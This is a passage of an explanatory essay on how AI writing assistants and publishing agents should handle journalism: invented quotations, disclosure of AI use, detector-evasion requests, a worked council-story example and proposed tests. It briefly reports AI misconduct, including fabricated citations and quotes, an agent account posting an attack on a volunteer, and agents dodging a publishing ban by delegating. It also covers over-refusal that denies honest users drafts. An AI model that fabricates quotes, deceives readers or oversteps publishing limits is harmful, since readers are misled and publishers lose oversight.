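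Developers also have usage policies, which bind the customer rather than guide the model. OpenAI warns in the Spec that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its policies. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 classed automatically generating journalistic content for publication as a high-risk use. It required review by a qualified person before publication, and disclosure when the output went directly to consumers. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited passing off AI content as solely human work to deceive others, and OpenAI's terms of use from the same month forbade customers from representing output as human-generated.

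These policies leave it unclear whether an ordinary byline counts as a claim that a person wrote every word. If it does, a great many users are violating them. A company would also struggle to enforce them because it rarely sees what its customers publish.

### From polishing a text to denying that AI was used

An assistant asked to polish a text should do only that, leaving quotations exactly as they are and keeping qualifiers such as "could" and "about". If it notices a factual error, it should point the error out and let the user decide. But OpenAI wants models to comment on such problems only in a conversation. When a developer has asked for only the edited text, the model should "just follow transformation instructions without comment". A newsroom that adds an "improve this paragraph" button to its publishing system should therefore give the model a separate field for warnings, so that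 users can see them.

Drafting a whole article from a reporter's notes is also reasonable. The main danger is that the assistant will mistake the reporter's shorthand for a quotation. If the notes contain "mayor fed up w/ delays", the assistant can write that the mayor is frustrated by the delays, but it can't put "fed up" in quotation marks until the reporter confirms that the mayor used those words.

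An assistant invents much less when it is given the source material. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received lists of papers and could cite up to about ten of them. In the first round, no model cited papers outside the list more than 1.2% of the time on average. If each text has ten citations, up to about one text in eight could still contain an invented one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate was 0.36%, it would be at most about one in 28. The models tested were small or older. A program can also remove every citation that isn't on the list, as the researchers did.

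When an assistant has no sources, what it can write depends largely on the article's subject. A current model can explain compound interest from what it learned in training, but it needs a record of last night's council meeting to report what happened there. If it doesn't have one, it should search, ask the user for material, or write an outline with gaps.

AI models can get facts wrong even when they can search the web. *NewsBench* (2026) tested four models on 3,135 prompts, giving them web search and instructions to admit uncertainty. The models differed sharply in factual accuracy, and only 57.1% of the responses from the weakest, Grok 4.3, passed. Models that cited better sources on average were not always more accurate, so claims still need checking even when the sources are good. The test used the versions available in May 2026, and newer models may well do better.

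A user's request may contain a false claim. If a user asks for a news article on why the mayor resigned, the assistant can easily write a plausible one even if the mayor is still in office. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The assistant should look for evidence of the resignation and tell the user if it finds none.

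If the user asks for a quotation from a real official but hasn't supplied one, the assistant should write the rest of the article and leave a marked gap for the quotation. Refusing the whole request would be an overreaction, since a reporter who writes "with a quote from the mayor" may have forgotten to attach it. If the user then asks the assistant to make up a quotation for a news story, it should decline that part and explain why in a sentence. It can offer questions to ask the mayor instead.

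Some invented quotations are legitimate. A novelist can have a prime minister say anything if readers will recognise the book as fiction. An editor testing a page layout may need a sentence of the right length, and the assistant can supply "[PLACEHOLDER: 20-word quote from the mayor]" or obvious nonsense. A realistic placeholder is riskier because somebody might forget to replace it.

Press officers also draft quotations for the people they work for. An assistant can help with this, because the words become the speaker's own when the speaker reads and approves them. It should put a label such as "Proposed quotation, not yet approved by the mayor" next to the quotation, so that the label stays with it if someone copies the paragraph. Sending a source a ready-made quotation is harder for a reporter to justify, because readers expect the source to have answered a question, so it is better to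 send questions.

A biography for an invented reporter is much harder to justify. It is meant to give readers reasons to trust someone who doesn't exist, as Sports Illustrated's profile of the outdoor reviewer Drew Ortiz did. An assistant should write such a biography for a character in a play, but not for a news site's staff page. It can offer the site an institutional byline with an accurate note on how the site produces its articles. If a real writer wants to use a pen name for safety, the assistant can write a truthful biography that leaves out identifying facts.

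The case is simpler when a user asks an assistant to add "No AI was used in this article" to a text it has just drafted, because the conversation shows that the sentence is false. The assistant should leave the sentence out, keep helping with the article and offer an accurate alternative. That alternative has to mention drafting if the assistant drafted everything, while a user who only had their spelling checked might say "I wrote this article myself and used AI to check the spelling."

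Some users ask an assistant to make a text less likely to trigger an AI detector. A person who wrote every word and fears a false accusation has a good reason to ask, and so does a researcher testing detectors. The assistant can usually help them by making the prose plainer and more specific. It should decline when the user says they want to get an AI-written column past an editor who prohibits AI-written work, since the purpose is to deceive the editor.

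### Whether to mention disclosure unasked

Most users who ask for a draft don't mention an AI label or a rule about AI use. One view is that the assistant should not raise disclosure either, because the user is an adult who knows the situation better than the assistant and will sign the text and answer for it. Help with writing is not dishonest in itself, as the comparison with ghostwriters showed.

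Privacy is another reason for an assistant not to raise disclosure. To judge whether disclosure matters, the assistant would need to ask where the text is going, who will sign it and what their employer allows. Someone who uses AI because they have dyslexia or are writing in a second language may not want to explain that. The assistant is also unlikely to know the relevant rule, because rules vary widely between publications.

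Lectures would be irritating too. OpenAI's article on the Spec includes an example in which a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI treats a reply that dwells on the ethics as a violation. An unrequested paragraph on honesty in journalism would be a similar mistake.

But readers want to know about AI use and have no say in the conversation. Silence can also harm the user. Jo Tarnawsky lost four articles under a rule that Crikey had never sent her, and a one-sentence reminder might have led her to ask about it. OpenAI already wants models to note "briefly and respectfully" when a conversation may conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. The October 2026 version goes further, saying in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the model should consider how the user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences" or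 a chance to think more carefully.

The effects of silence, a single mention and a refusal depend on who is asking:

| Assistant's response | User who doesn't know the rule | User who means to hide AI use | User with nothing to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | May break the rule by accident | Gets the draft | Gets the draft |
| One mention | Can check the rule first | Gets the draft and ignores the mention | Reads one unnecessary sentence |
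| Refusal | Gets no draft | Goes to another assistant or hides the purpose | Gets no draft |

Mentioning disclosure once seems best, because it helps the only group an assistant can help and barely inconveniences the others. Refusing mostly hurts honest users, since dishonest ones can leave out where the text is going. Refusal makes sense only when the request is for something deceptive, such as a false statement that no AI was used.

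An assistant should also raise disclosure only when it is likely to matter. It doesn't need to do so for an email, a wedding speech or a text in which it only corrected punctuation. It should do so when it has drafted or substantially rewritten something that the user plans to publish as journalism or under an opinion byline, or when the user names a publication whose rule it can look up. If someone says the column is for the Washington Post, the assistant could write: "The Post asks guest writers to confirm that AI did not create or manipulate their text. You couldn't truthfully confirm that for this draft."

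The assistant should put its reminder about the disclosure rule in the conversation, not in the draft, where it might be published by mistake, as other chatbot remarks have been. If the user says they know the rule or don't want to discuss it, the assistant should drop the subject.

A user can ignore the reminder and mislead readers anyway, so some people will think it is too weak. But the assistant can't attach a label that survives copying, and the publisher can still ask the contributor directly. Newsrooms can also improve on a general reminder by putting their own rules in their assistant's instructions. The assistant could then tell a reporter, for example, that the paper allows suggested headlines but not drafted paragraphs.

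### A council story without a quote from the mayor

Suppose a reporter asks an assistant for a 400-word story on a council vote "with a quote from the mayor", and supplies only the minutes of a meeting on 10 November. The town and the minutes here are invented:

> Present: the Mayor, Cllr J. Marsh (chair), and ten other councillors. Item 6, Station Road car park. Officers recommended charging £1.20 an hour from 1 February, Monday to Saturday, with the first 30 minutes free. Disabled drivers would be exempt. The estimated income of £85,000 a year would go towards footpath repairs, subject to the budget. Of the three residents who spoke, two said the charge would drive shoppers away and one said commuters filled the car park before the shops opened. Cllr Patel moved that the first hour be free. The amendment was lost by 4 votes to 7. The motion was carried by 6 votes to 4. Officers will report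 back after 12 months. The Mayor thanked officers and residents.

A poor reply would be exactly 400 words long and might begin like this:

> Shoppers reacted with fury as Eastbrook councillors voted to end free parking at Station Road. Mayor Jane Marsh defended the move. "This was a difficult decision, but it secures the future of our town centre," she said.

This reads like a local news story, but almost everything in it goes beyond the minutes. The minutes don't show that parking was free before, that any shoppers were furious, or that the mayor is a woman called Jane. The invented quotation is the most serious problem, because it may have the mayor defending a policy that the real mayor voted against. Four councillors opposed the charge, and the minutes don't record whether the mayor was one of them.

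A good reply would contain a shorter draft:

> Drivers will pay £1.20 an hour to use Eastbrook's Station Road car park from 1 February, after a vote by the town council. The charge will apply from Monday to Saturday. The first 30 minutes will be free, and disabled drivers will not have to pay. Councillors approved the plan by 6 votes to 4 on 10 November. They had earlier voted 7 to 4 against Cllr Patel's proposal to make the first hour free. Officers estimate that the charge will raise £85,000 a year. The money would go towards footpath repairs, subject to the council's budget. Two residents told the meeting that the charge would drive shoppers away. A third said that commuters filled the car park before the shops opened. [QUOTE NEEDED FROM THE MAYOR, CLLR J. MARSH] Officers will report back on the charge after 12 months.

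It would add a table linking the claims to the minutes:

| Claim in the draft | Passage in the minutes | Note |
|---|---|---|
| £1.20 an hour from 1 February | "a charge of £1.20 an hour from 1 February" | Matches |
| Monday to Saturday, 30 minutes free, disabled drivers exempt | "Monday to Saturday, with the first 30 minutes free. Disabled drivers exempt" | Matches |
| Approved by 6 votes to 4 | "Motion carried, 6 votes to 4" | See doubt 1 |
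| First-hour proposal rejected by 7 votes to 4 | "Amendment lost, 4 votes to 7" | Larger number now comes first |
| £85,000 a year for footpath repairs | "Estimated income £85,000 a year, to go towards footpath repairs, subject to the budget" | See doubt 2 |
| Residents' comments | "Two said the charge would drive shoppers away. One said commuters filled the car park" | Paraphrased in the minutes, so not quoted |
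| Report after 12 months | "Officers to report back after 12 months" | Matches |
| Mayor's view of the charge | None | Left as a gap |

Below the table, the assistant would list its two doubts:

1. The minutes list 11 people present but only 10 votes on the final motion. Did somebody abstain or leave?
2. The minutes don't say whether the £85,000 is before or after the cost of collecting the charge.

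The reporter can settle both with one call to the council.

The draft is only about 140 words, and the assistant should explain that the minutes don't contain enough for 400. OpenAI similarly wants a model to say explicitly when it can't carry out an instruction, and then do the rest. If the assistant has web search, it can look for the officers' report before leaving the user to find more material. Otherwise it can suggest details to add, such as the current parking charge, the residents' names and the mayor's reply to two or three questions. It might end with one sentence on disclosure: "If your paper labels AI-drafted stories, this one would count."

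The table takes the reporter a minute or two to read, which matters on a busy day. For longer articles, the assistant could show only the claims that don't match their source exactly and provide the full table on request. OpenAI similarly recommends that long accounts of a model's actions give the key points first, with a detailed audit trail for users who want it.

The table can also be wrong. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested three small models that wrote reports from collections of documents and cited their sources. On a collection about AI and the environment, GPT-OSS 20B produced no invalid citations and scored 0.92 for claim support, but its hallucination index was 22.5, compared with 1.83 for Qwen 3 14B. On a different collection, GPT-OSS 20B's index was 1.5. A newsroom that wants to run a model on its own computers, perhaps to protect confidential files, should therefore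 test it on the kind of documents it will use.

### Whether models invent quotations when asked

Published tests of whether models will fabricate a quotation or a source on request are hard to find. The closest, *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025), used 14 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. Some of its prompts asked for a believable fake headline that "sounds like it could come from a real news source", but the instructions also described the headlines as fictional. A model may have complied because the task looked like harmless fiction, and a fake headline need not attribute words to a real person.

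*NewsBench* measured how well models answer ordinary requests, and the citation experiment measured how often they stray from a list by accident. Neither included requests to deceive anyone.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to check its models against its own rules, the Model Spec. The tests are meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples, so even a high score would be little evidence of how a model handles invented quotations in news stories. OpenAI would need to test that separately.

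The council story could serve as the basis of a useful test. Researchers could give each model the same minutes with five different requests:

| Request | Right response |
|---|---|
| A news story "with a quote from the mayor" | Write the story and leave a gap |
| A news story with a made-up quote that "nobody will check" | Write the story without the quote and explain why |
| A short story in which the mayor speaks | Write the dialogue |
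| A page layout with a dummy quote | Supply a marked placeholder |
| A press officer's draft quote for the mayor to approve | Write it and mark it as unapproved |

The last three are essential, because without them a model that wrote the stories but never supplied a quotation for any purpose would get a perfect score. The researchers should also count smaller made-up details, such as a first name for the mayor, and repeat the test with real officials, because a model has more material about them to imitate.

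A test of whether a model invents quotations would need many attempts. If the model invented none in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a newspaper group that made 1,000 such requests a year might get about 30 false quotations, so a clean result on 100 attempts would not justify skipping the check of quotations against their sources.

### Agents that publish without a human reading first

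An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, and one of those tools can be a publishing system. The account that posted the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer, may be an example.

When no person reads the text before publication, nobody will see the gap, the table or the list of doubts in the council example. The agent can't pass a doubtful claim to a reporter, so it has to resolve the doubt, leave the claim out or hold back the article. It should also treat more claims as doubtful. If an agent publishes 20 meeting summaries a day and one in 100 contains a serious error, it will publish a serious error about every five days, and each will stay online until somebody complains.

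An agent may also fill in the byline and the AI label, which a chat assistant leaves to the user. It should then be as strict about the name as about the facts. It should not put a reporter's name on a story the reporter hasn't seen, as happened to Kaitlin Durbin at Cleveland.com. If the publisher has given no instructions, the safest default is an institutional byline and a visible statement that AI wrote the text. European Union law requires a label on unreviewed AI text about matters of public interest, whatever the publisher's instructions.

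Under the October 2026 Model Spec, according to Mowshowitz, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary. An agent asked to post a false story on what appears to be a practice website should therefore allow for the possibility that the site is public. The Spec also has a rule against getting around a restriction by delegating. If a newspaper bars its agent from publishing, the agent should not ask a second agent to publish the story.

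The same revision moved OpenAI's rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level. An explicit instruction can now override it, so a website owner could presumably tell an agent to publish everything at once without reporting back. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an AI model's response that it makes no practical difference, because users could already do much the same.

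Website owners have good reasons to want some automatic publishing. Nobody may be awake to approve an earthquake alert, and a small site may be unable to afford an editor for every council meeting. A sensible compromise is to let the agent publish only what a program can check. If every name, number and quotation in a summary matches the minutes, the agent could post it with a label and a link to the source, and save the rest as drafts for a person to read. This check won't catch every misleading sentence, so it suits routine summaries much better than accusations against named people.

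The agent also needs a person to send complaints to. If the mayor writes that a summary is wrong, that person should read the message, and the agent should not be able to close the complaint itself. If the agent has no quote from the mayor, it should publish the story without one.
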